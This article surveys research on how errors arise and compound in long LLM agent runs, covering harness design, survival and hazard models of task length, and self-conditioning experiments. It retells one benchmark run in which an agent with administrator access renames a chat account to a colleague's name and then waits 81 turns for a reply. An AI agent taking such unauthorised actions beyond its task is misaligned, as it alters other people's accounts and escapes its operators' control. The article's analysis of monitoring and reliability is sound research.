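# Where errors arise in multi-step LLM agent runs, and how sampling many runs reveals them

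## How an agent run unfolds, and three ways to look for its errors

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a program that connects the model to tools. The model writes a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do agents that browse the web, fill in forms or message people. A task can take a handful of these exchanges or several hundred. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops.

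Failures in long runs are hard to trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands the user in its first step and builds on the misunderstanding, showing no sign of trouble until it enters an endless loop. Fixing such an agent requires knowing where in the run errors arise and which method finds the errors that recur across runs, rather than those that happen only once.

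### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the model does anything, a program assembles its input, usually called the prompt. For Codex, this includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the current working directory. The user's request comes last.

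The model reads the prompt and generates a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the program executes it and appends both the call and its output to the prompt. The model then reads the whole lengthened prompt and generates another response. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Researchers call one pass through the cycle a step or a turn, but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the final message.

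The program around the model is called the harness. The model only writes text, including requests to open a file or click a button. The harness builds the model's input, runs the tools, keeps the record and applies any limits that end a run early. It also manages the length of the input, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle in one call. Once a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction. Codex doesn't rely on a conversation stored on the server, so each request must include all the information about the run that the model needs.

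This is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A harness can drop a constraint while shortening the history, or let a run continue long after it has stopped making progress. A better model would not necessarily fix either problem.

### What the model reads at step 50

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), write it as a chain:

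τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the initial context, meaning the prompt as it stands before the model has written anything. G₁ is the text that the model generates at the first step, including its tool calls, and R₁ is the response of the environment, which covers everything outside the model and harness that the agent reads or changes: files, websites, databases, people. The sign ⊕ means "followed by", and K is the number of steps. What the model reads at step k is then everything before G_k:

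C_k = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ … ⊕ G_{k−1} ⊕ R_{k−1}

The formula is exact only for harnesses that append text and never remove any. Codex works this way until compaction begins. For example, if the working directory changes mid-run, Codex adds a new message about it and leaves the earlier message in place.

The initial prompt's share of the input shrinks as a run goes on, because C₁ has a fixed length while every step adds one G and one R. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) measured how much the R's add in 600 released runs of coding agents (two models, each in two harnesses). The median tool result is short, between 118 and 286 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), depending on the combination of model and harness. A minority of long results raises the average, which works out to roughly 450 tokens per turn from the paper's figures for the different types of turn. By step 50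 the model therefore has about 22,000 tokens of tool results in its input. If, for example, the initial prompt is 4,000 tokens long and the model adds 200 tokens of its own at each step, the prompt makes up about a ninth of the input at step 50 and about 6 per cent at step 100.

Runs often reach step 50. The median run in Kumar and Pandey's four groups lasted between 60 and 134 turns. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software issues, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 42 turns for a smaller model and 70 to 74 for a larger one from the same family. The pattern also appears outside benchmarks. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), by He, Fan and colleagues, reports that in real users' sessions with recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool results take up the largest part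 of the accumulated text and keep growing as the session goes on.

A short instruction can govern a whole run, however small its share of the tokens. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) explains in its cost analysis that each call to the model includes the original task and the history, so a sentence such as "ask before deleting anything" is still there at step 50. Codex also marks its inputs by role, and system and developer messages carry more weight than user messages. The arithmetic shows only that by step 50, most of the text that could mislead the model has arrived since the start, and that the model wrote some of it.

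### A run that waited 81 turns

One released trajectory shows how an error can start partway through a run. It comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a small imaginary software firm with a real code repository, file server, project tracker and chat application. Other language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In many of the benchmark's 175 tasks, the agent has to get information from a colleague that the task description leaves out.

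In the run that Wang and colleagues retell, the agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository is, then clone the repository (make a local copy) and start a server. The agent is logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner". It then sends its question to someone else at the firm, in a message addressed to Alex, and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that no reply has come. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing cloned, no server running and the account still renamed.

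(Xu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same episode in two sentences, with one difference: in their version the agent renames "another user". Wang and colleagues, who worked through the log event by event, have it rename its own account.)

The usual checks would pass nearly all of this run. Opening an administration page is a valid click. The renaming is a well-formed edit that the chat server accepts, and the message goes out through the right application. Waiting is normal after asking a colleague a question, and nothing is wrong with it for the first turn or two. No command is malformed and nothing crashes. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step is a familiar model error and that the damage comes from how the steps connect.

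Renaming an account to match the person you are looking for is a very strange thing to do, and Xu and colleagues list it among mistakes that surprise because people seldom make them. But it looks strange only to a reader who knows the task. Administrators often rename accounts for good reasons, so checking the click without the task gives no reason to flag it.

The log has 201 events, of which 98 are actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Both came before the waiting began, so within roughly the first 17 actions. Wang and colleagues also note that two of the results returned to the agent contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did nothing with either.

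### Error, symptom, failure

Describing this run requires four terms that everyday speech mixes up. An error is a wrong action or a false belief that enters at some step, where "belief" means only that the model treats something as settled in its later text. An error can be harmless, since the agent may notice and correct it. A failure is a run that ends without meeting the requirements of the task. A symptom is a visible sign that something has gone wrong, such as a loop, a stall or a wrong final answer. The decisive error is the one whose correction, judged in hindsight, would have saved the run.

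The renamed-account run contains at least three errors: the renaming, the message to the wrong person, and the belief that Alex Turner has received the question. The waiting is a symptom, and the failure is that the repository and server are missing.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the origin of a failure, which is the earliest deviation that led to it, from the decisive step, which is the one whose correction would have prevented it, and the two can differ. They place the origin of this failure at the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. The decisive step, though, seems to have been the message to the wrong colleague. If the agent had left the account alone and still sent that message, it would probably have waited just the same. The real Alex Turner, however, might well have answered a message even after the renaming. The log shows only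 the order of events, so testing this would require running the agent again from the step in question with the error corrected.

Calling the run a "failure" also doesn't capture its side effects. Suppose the agent had renamed the account, then happened to find the repository by another route and started the server. The run would have met the task's stated goal, but the wrong account would still have a colleague's name on it. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish completing a task from completing it using only authorised actions. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not undo the renaming, because the account is in a system that the reset does not affect.

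### What each method would have seen

People who want better agents mostly do one of three things, and each looks at a different part of the chain.

Prompt tuning works on C₁. A developer, or an automatic optimizer, rewrites the agent's instructions, runs the agent again and keeps the version that succeeds more often, while the model itself stays as it was. Here a line such as "look colleagues up in the directory, and never edit user accounts" might well have prevented the whole episode. The difficulty is knowing to write it. A developer who has only the result of the run knows that no server is running, and nothing in that fact suggests a sentence about user accounts. An optimizer that works from scores alone could hit on the right wording by trial, though it would have no description of the error that the wording had removed. (Some optimizers read the trajectories as well, in which case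 they are already doing a form of trajectory monitoring.)

In output sampling, the developer runs the agent many times, or uses existing runs, and scores only the final results. A scorer that checks for a cloned repository and a running server would fail the renamed-account run on both, just as it would if the network had been down. Partial credit shows roughly how far the agent got, but not why it got no further. Xu and colleagues split each task into checkpoints worth points. Half of the score depends on the fraction of points earned, and the other half is given only for a perfect run, so an agent with 4 points out of 8 scores 0.25.

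Suppose a developer samples 1,000 runs of the same task, of which 700 succeed and 300 fail. This gives a dependable success rate, which a single run can't, because repeated runs of the same agent often end differently. Two other measures describe this variation: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. But suppose the agent renamed an account in 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes. The scores don't show that these 50 runs have the renaming in common. If a new prompt raised the number of successes to 740, the developer couldn't tell from the scores whether it had stopped the renaming or fixed something else.

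Trajectory monitoring means reading the G's and R's in between. A fixed rule, a person or another language model can do this, either during the run or afterwards. A rule that flags every change to the user directory would have caught the renaming as it happened. A rule that counts consecutive turns of waiting would have fired perhaps ten turns into the stall. A person, or a model acting as judge, could have compared the name in the task with the recipient of the message. But somebody has to think of rules in advance, and hardly anyone would have thought to check for the renaming before seeing it. A judge that reads one step at a time may well accept "still waiting for a reply" as reasonable all 81 times.

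The other obstacle is volume. A person can read the 201 events in one run, but a thousand such runs contain about 200,000. Huo and colleagues point out that the record of one long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. They also observe that developers who inspect trajectories rarely turn what they notice into automatic checks, so the next person has to start again. Even a careful reading of one run cannot show whether the renaming was a one-off or a recurring error. The reader has to compare runs, recognise the 50 cases as the same kind of error and count them, including those in runs that succeeded, which gives a prevalence of 5 per cent. Researchers call this corpus-level analysis. It requires both the many runs of output sampling and the close reading of trajectory monitoring.

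How useful that reading is depends on where errors usually begin. If most come from vague or wrong instructions in C₁, better wording should remove them and raise the final scores. If they come from a choice in some G, a misleading R, or the harness in between, a developer may have to find the step before knowing what to change. In the renamed-account run, Wang and colleagues placed the error's origin in a G within the first fifth of the agent's actions. That is only one run, and its instructions were clear, as far as anyone has reported.

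## Mathematical models of how errors build up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes an error at any single step can still fail most long tasks. The simple calculation that shows this relies on assumptions that don't hold in real runs. Models without those assumptions account for when errors occur in a run and whether the agent repairs them, but it is much harder to tell which of these models is right from final results alone.

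### Independent steps, no recovery

Suppose a task needs n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run. Two correct steps in a row have probability p × p, and n correct steps have probability pⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

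*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls H the horizon length and rounds it up to a whole step. With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 and a target success rate of s = 0.5, H is 0.693 / 0.01005, or 68.97, so the probability of success drops below one half at step 69.

| Accuracy per step | Success falls below 50% at step | Success falls below 90% at step |
|---|---|---|
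| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) almost equals the error rate 1 − p, so the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point on a test of single steps but lets the agent go about ten times as far. Long runs still require very high accuracy per step, however. The median coding-agent runs in the previous section lasted between 60 and 134 turns. At 99 per cent accuracy per turn, 55 per cent of 60-turn runs would contain no error, compared with only 26 per cent of 134-turn runs.

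### Where the assumptions fail

The formula needs a fixed n, a constant p, steps that don't influence one another, and no recovery.

Errors can also change the number of steps in a run. Wang and colleagues distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, and note that with repeated failures, a task requiring twenty operations can take eighty. Using a run's observed length as n in pⁿ therefore counts some of the consequences of errors as new chances to err.

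The value of p also changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as their runs went on, partly because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its input contains its own earlier ones.

Errors in successive steps are far from independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent trajectories, most of which have every step labelled correct or incorrect. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, which the agents carried out in a terminal, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

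Because errors bunch in this way, average accuracy is a poor guide to how many runs will be error-free. If the two software rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, a 28-step run (the average length in the software tasks) would have a 25 per cent chance of containing no errors. With bunched errors, the chance is 0.97²⁸, or 43 per cent, because about the same average number of errors falls in fewer runs.

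Part of the bunching may come from the tasks. If some tasks are so hard that the agent gets most steps wrong, wrong steps will follow wrong steps even when none causes the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data cover 22 models and 108 tool-use tasks, with three runs of each combination, and the comparison uses the 488 combinations in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee derives a usual path for each task from successful runs by other families of models. According to Wang and colleagues, when a tool call left this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. Leaving the usual path isn't always an error, but the result suggests that hard tasks don't explain all of the bunching.

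The last assumption, that one error ruins the run, is also false. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 30.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake still solved the task.

### A model in which the agent can recover

Wang and colleagues describe a small model with three states. A run is clean if nothing is wrong so far. It is contaminated if it contains an error that the agent could still put right, and failed once the damage is permanent. At each step the run moves between states with these probabilities:

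| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of introducing an error, r the chance of finding and repairing it, and b the chance that it becomes permanent. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. If r = 0.25, a run that starts clean has a 0.97 chance of being clean after one step and a 0.03 chance of being contaminated. After two steps, the chance that it is clean is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.948. The chance that it is contaminated is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.70, or 0.050, and the chance that it has failed is the remaining 0.0015.

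Over 100 steps, r makes a large difference. With no repair (r = 0), 11 per cent of runs have not failed by the end and 5 per cent are clean. With r = 0.25, 64 per cent have not failed and 58 per cent are clean.

The reason is a race between repair and permanent damage. A contaminated run eventually leaves that state, and the chance that it leaves by failing is b / (r + b). With r = 0 this is 1, so every error is fatal sooner or later. With r = 0.25 it is 0.05 / 0.30, or one in six. When errors are rare, the long-run chance of failing at any step is therefore roughly

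q × b / (r + b)

which is 3 per cent per step without repair and about 0.5 per cent with it. Better accuracy could achieve the same thing without any repair, but q would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r. That holds where r starts near zero, as it did in the renamed-account run, whose agent never acted on the evidence of its mistake. If an agent already repairs most of its errors, lowering q may be the easier way to improve it. And repair doesn't make long runs safe. At step 500, even with r = 0.25, only about 10 per cent of runs would not have failed.

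Measurements from real agents suggest a low r, at least where the surroundings give little feedback. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had computer-use agents resume their own runs after something had gone wrong, without telling them so. Across six models, the agents noticed the problem in 19.8 to 37.7 per cent of cases, with average delays of 9.3 to 42.1 steps. If agents repair a third of their errors before the damage is permanent, which is close to Rahman and colleagues' overall recovery figure, then r = 0.025 when b = 0.05. At these rates, 22 per cent of runs would not have failed by step 100.

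The rate also depends on the task as well as the agent. Rahman and colleagues report that agents solved the task despite a mistake 72 per cent of the time in software work and 19 per cent of the time in computer use. They attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error that the agent missed. In the three-state model, adding such a test raises r and does not change q.

### Hazard, and Ord's half-life

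Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, describes all these models with one quantity. The hazard at step t, written λₜ, is the chance that a run which has gone well so far goes wrong at that step. The chance of getting through N steps is then

S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

If every λ equals 1 − p, this is pᴺ again. Most errors occur near the start of the run if the hazard falls over time, and later if it rises.

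The hazard of failure can rise during a run even when errors arrive at a steady rate. In the three-state model without repair, the hazard of a first error is 3 per cent at every step. The hazard of failure is zero at the first step, because a clean run can't fail directly. It reaches 1.1 per cent at step 11 and 2.5 per cent at step 51, then levels off near 3 per cent. It rises because a larger share of the surviving runs carry an error, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

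Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent still on course has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (a constant hazard rate). The minutes measure human working time, not agent steps, because the data came from METR, a research organisation that times people on a set of tasks and then has agents attempt the same tasks. Under this model, an agent's success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks.

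Under the proposal, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. The 99 per cent length should be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent length. Ord suggested that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

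Human success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6 per cent success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

### Do hazards fall during a task?

Ord changed position in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. A Weibull curve has the form

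S(t) = exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

where a sets the time scale and k the shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's half-life. With k below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. The fitted k was below 1 for every model. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), reports, the values clustered around 0.6 for agents, with little change as models improved, and the value for people was about 0.37. Better models had a lower hazard at all times, but it fell in much the same way.

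Predictions from a constant hazard and from k = 0.6 differ modestly near the middle of the curve and very widely at the ends. If an agent succeeds at half of all 60-minute tasks, a constant hazard predicts 25 per cent success at 120 minutes, and k = 0.6 predicts 35 per cent. The task length at which the agent would succeed 99 per cent of the time is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds under k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts this length twenty times higher than the Weibull does. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows the task lengths at which agents reach 99 per cent reliability.

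*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the fitted curves can't support reading a falling hazard as evidence that a run is less likely to fail once it has survived its early steps. The curves therefore don't justify looking for errors mainly in the early steps of failed runs.

The difficulty is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 1 per cent per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 10 per cent per minute:

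| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | One run succeeds, all tasks | Two runs both succeed, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 86% | 22% | 54% | 40% |
| 30 min | 74% | 5% | 40% | 28% |
| 60 min | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 15% |
| 120 min | 30% | 0% | 15% | 5% |

An analyst who sees only the overall success rate of single runs would calculate a hazard of 4.1 per cent per minute over the first 15 minutes and 1.0 per cent per minute between 60 and 120 minutes. The hazard appears to fall to about a quarter of its starting value, even though it is constant within every task. This happens because agents fail nearly all the longer hard tasks, so the estimate for longer tasks mostly reflects the easy ones.

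Zhao proves that whenever a log-logistic curve's shape parameter, β, is at most 1, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly. For Weibull fits, Zhao uses a model in which each task has a fixed difficulty that multiplies its hazard throughout. Under this model, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within tasks is at least 0.6. It could be 0.6, 1 or 2, and more tasks or a better-fitting curve wouldn't help, since all three values can produce the same curve. When Zhao simulated constant-hazard tasks of mixed difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the fitted k was 0.53. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

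### What a second run of each task adds

Running each task twice helps because agreement between the two runs shows how much of the curve's shape comes from differences among tasks. If tasks of a given length differ greatly in difficulty, the two runs will tend to agree, because both succeed on an easy task and both fail on a hard one. If the tasks are all equally hard, success in one run doesn't help predict the outcome of the other.

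In Zhao's model, a task with difficulty Z and length t has success probability exp(−Z(t/a)ᵏ). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, and squaring doubles the exponent to −2Z(t/a)ᵏ. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent. So, averaged over all difficulties,

chance that two runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

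Succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a longer task, and how much longer depends on k. The longer task is 2 times as long if the hazard is constant, 3.2 times if k is 0.6, and 1.4 times if k is 2.

In the table above, two runs both succeed on 28 per cent of 30-minute tasks, which is the single-run rate at 60 minutes. This factor of 2 between the task lengths indicates a constant hazard, which the single-run rates alone didn't reveal. If all 30-minute tasks had been equally hard, both runs would have succeeded only 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 per cent, of the time. The single-run rate doesn't fall that low until about 116 minutes, and that factor of almost four would have meant that the hazard really does fall.

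Zhao applied the method to METR's records, which include repeated runs. In the newer of two data releases, ten models had a 50 per cent success rate at a task length of 100 minutes or more. For nine of them, the main analysis estimated a rising hazard, and the entire 95 per cent interval was in the rising range. The estimate of k for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.9. None of the main analyses gave an interval entirely in the falling range.

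However, when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. The method is also valid only if the two runs are independent for a given task. If both ran at the same time on a faulty server, they would fail together for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the extra agreement would look like a rising hazard. Zhao's test for such correlation had little power to detect it. The repeated runs therefore weaken the claim that hazards fall, but they don't firmly establish that hazards rise.

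### Are the first steps of a long task as hard as a short task?

These estimates compare separate METR tasks of different lengths, rather than different points within one run. Treating k as a description of a single run requires assuming that the first 30 minutes of a 60-minute task are as hard as a complete 30-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

The hazard may well differ between short and long tasks. A longer task may come with a longer brief or a larger codebase, which the agent has to deal with from the first step. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1 per cent per minute in 30-minute tasks and a constant 1.5 per cent per minute in 60-minute tasks. Success is then 74 per cent at 30 minutes and 41 per cent at 60. An analyst who assumed the same constant hazard for all tasks would use the 30-minute result to predict 55 per cent success at 60 minutes. The lower observed rate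 would lead the analyst to conclude that the hazard rises during a task, even though it is constant within tasks of each length.

Final results generally can't show when it is wrong to treat a short task as the opening of a longer one, however many times each task is run. As long as success rates fall with task length, a single declining curve can be drawn through them under that assumption. Zhao proves that this description fits the final results as well as the true one does. The assumption failed in four preregistered experiments on artificial step-by-step tasks, where the same opening steps went worse when they were part of a longer task. Whether it also fails on agent tasks like METR's remains open.

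### What requires a look inside the run

Records of whether a run is still correct partway through remove much of this ambiguity. For runs of one fixed length, if the hazard isn't rising on average, the share of runs still correct at step 50 should be at least as large as the share of pairs of runs on the same task that are both correct at step 25. Zhao's check of this kind compares the same runs at different steps, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. It does need a person or program to judge whether each run is correct at step 25, which can't be read from a final score.

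*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) takes a fuller approach and estimates the transitions directly. It groups the steps of recorded runs into states by features such as the type of tool, an error code, or whether the step is a retry, then counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. To guard against misuse, it tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next or whether the state before it matters too. It also compares the predicted time to success with the observed time, which can reveal probabilities that drift during the run. On seven sets of controlled traces, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by each step stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the share in held-out runs. The method has not yet been tested on raw trajectories from the usual agent benchmarks. Because it sorts steps by visible features, it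 may also put a contaminated run in the same state as a clean one. For most of the renamed-account run, for example, the agent would have looked like any other agent waiting for a reply.

None of these mathematical models contains a term for the prompt, the LLM's choices or what the tools return, so a 1 per cent error rate looks the same whether it comes from an ambiguous instruction or a misread file. Repeated runs narrow down the cause slightly. If an agent with the same prompt succeeds at a task in one run and fails in the next, something that differed between the runs must have contributed, even if a vague prompt allowed it. When every run of a task fails, the cause may be the instructions, a tool that always returns the same misleading result, or a task beyond the LLM's ability. Telling these apart requires finding the first wrong step, checking what the LLM had read by then, and running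 the agent again with that input changed.

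## Controlled experiments on how earlier steps change later ones

Hard tasks alone can make errors cluster, so researchers must hold the task fixed and vary the earlier steps to test whether those steps cause later errors. The cleanest experiments use tasks so simple that little else can go wrong, but that simplicity also makes it uncertain how far the results apply to agents that use real tools.

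### A running sum with a false history

Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests only whether a model can carry out a plan it is given. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. Because the model is given all the knowledge it needs in the dictionary and the plan in the words, any mistake is an execution error.

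A turn counts as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was 50 when it should have been 43, and the next word is worth 7, an answer of 57 is correct. Carrying an old error forward therefore doesn't by itself lower the score at later turns.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy per turn started near 100 per cent and fell, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent would have produced the same result.

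The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, any drop between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. Raising the share of wrong answers didn't change the length, so any further drop had to come from the errors. They found that accuracy fell with length and fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is the self-conditioning effect.

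Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so size didn't remove self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect of earlier errors. The Qwen3 "thinking" models, trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first, were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may push the models towards getting the task right rather than continuing the pattern of the earlier text. Another possible reason is that the models aren't given their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reason afresh each time. The reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer to earlier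 answers.

Copying accounts for some errors of this kind in other tasks. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after reading wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75 per cent of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the input. Copying explains less in the running-sum task, where the right answer changes at every turn.

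Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, because the task requires only the latest total. An agent whose harness kept only the last few turns would lose its instructions. Asking the model to check its previous total before each update worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

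A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single response while staying at least 80 per cent accurate. The 2025 results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models now have successors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. These counts only measure work within one response, so a model with a high count could still do badly over many rounds of tool use.

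The amount of work per turn matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models write out a counter, read it back, and increase it by one at each turn. The counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed. However, inserting blocks of text into the input harmed the counter far more than the other work at each step.

### The same first steps in a longer task

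Models that reason before answering still lose accuracy when a task gets longer, even if nobody has put errors into their input. Zhao showed this in the four preregistered experiments that tested the prefix assumption. The model receives a starting digit, x₀, and two lists of numbers, a and b. It must then calculate

x_k = a_k × x_{k−1} + b_k

for each k in turn and report all the values in one response. The 24-step version of each problem consists of the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, with the same numbers. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran the model eight times on each problem at each length.

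In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 per cent) when those steps were the whole task. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 runs (72 per cent). The gap was 13 to 14 percentage points in the second experiment, depending on the sampling settings, and 9.5 points in the third. It was 31.5 points in the fourth, which used gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, and compared the first 48 steps of 48-step and 96-step tasks.

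A longer version has longer lists in the prompt and also requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two differences, Zhao added versions with long lists in which the model had to report only the first half of the values. These versions need an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so Zhao also measured the effect of that sentence.

| Change | Accuracy lost, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy lost, gpt-oss-20b |
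|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for twice as many steps | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

The longer lists did most of the damage on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. On the first model they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, though the model also wrote 1.42 times as much in response. Asking for more steps had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B in this experiment, and a small one in the previous experiment. On gpt-oss-20b the effect was substantial, but some of it came from runs that gave no readable answer. Leaving those runs out reduces it to 8.2 points. (The last change also removes the extra sentence, so it isn't a pure test of asking for more.)

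The lists are in the initial prompt, so much of this decline comes from something present before the first step. The decline also doesn't depend on errors carrying over from one step to the next. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate sums that didn't use earlier results, Qwen3-8B still lost 3.6 points on the first half of the longer task.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rates returned to those of an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and contained none of the model's earlier reasoning, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these changes helped. An agent could restart this way only if something had verified the intermediate result.

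### Does self-conditioning occur in real tool use?

Sinha and colleagues used other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs to make a rough estimate of how many failures happened because the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. The annotators had blamed this for about 20 per cent of failures in GAIA (questions that require searching and reading files), 33 per cent in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world).

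These figures show how often failures look like self-conditioning, but they don't establish that self-conditioning caused them. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't generate a better option. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement, and give this as a reason for using an artificial task. The annotations also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents repeat mistakes and succeed anyway.

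*Capable but Unreliable* describes a similar drift away from a task's usual path. Lee defines this path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the set combined. If the set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus two others, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than the same model's failed runs on the same task. The difference was not clear halfway through the runs and became marked only towards the end. Lee concludes that agents leave the usual path gradually, and that a single early mistake doesn't decide the outcome.

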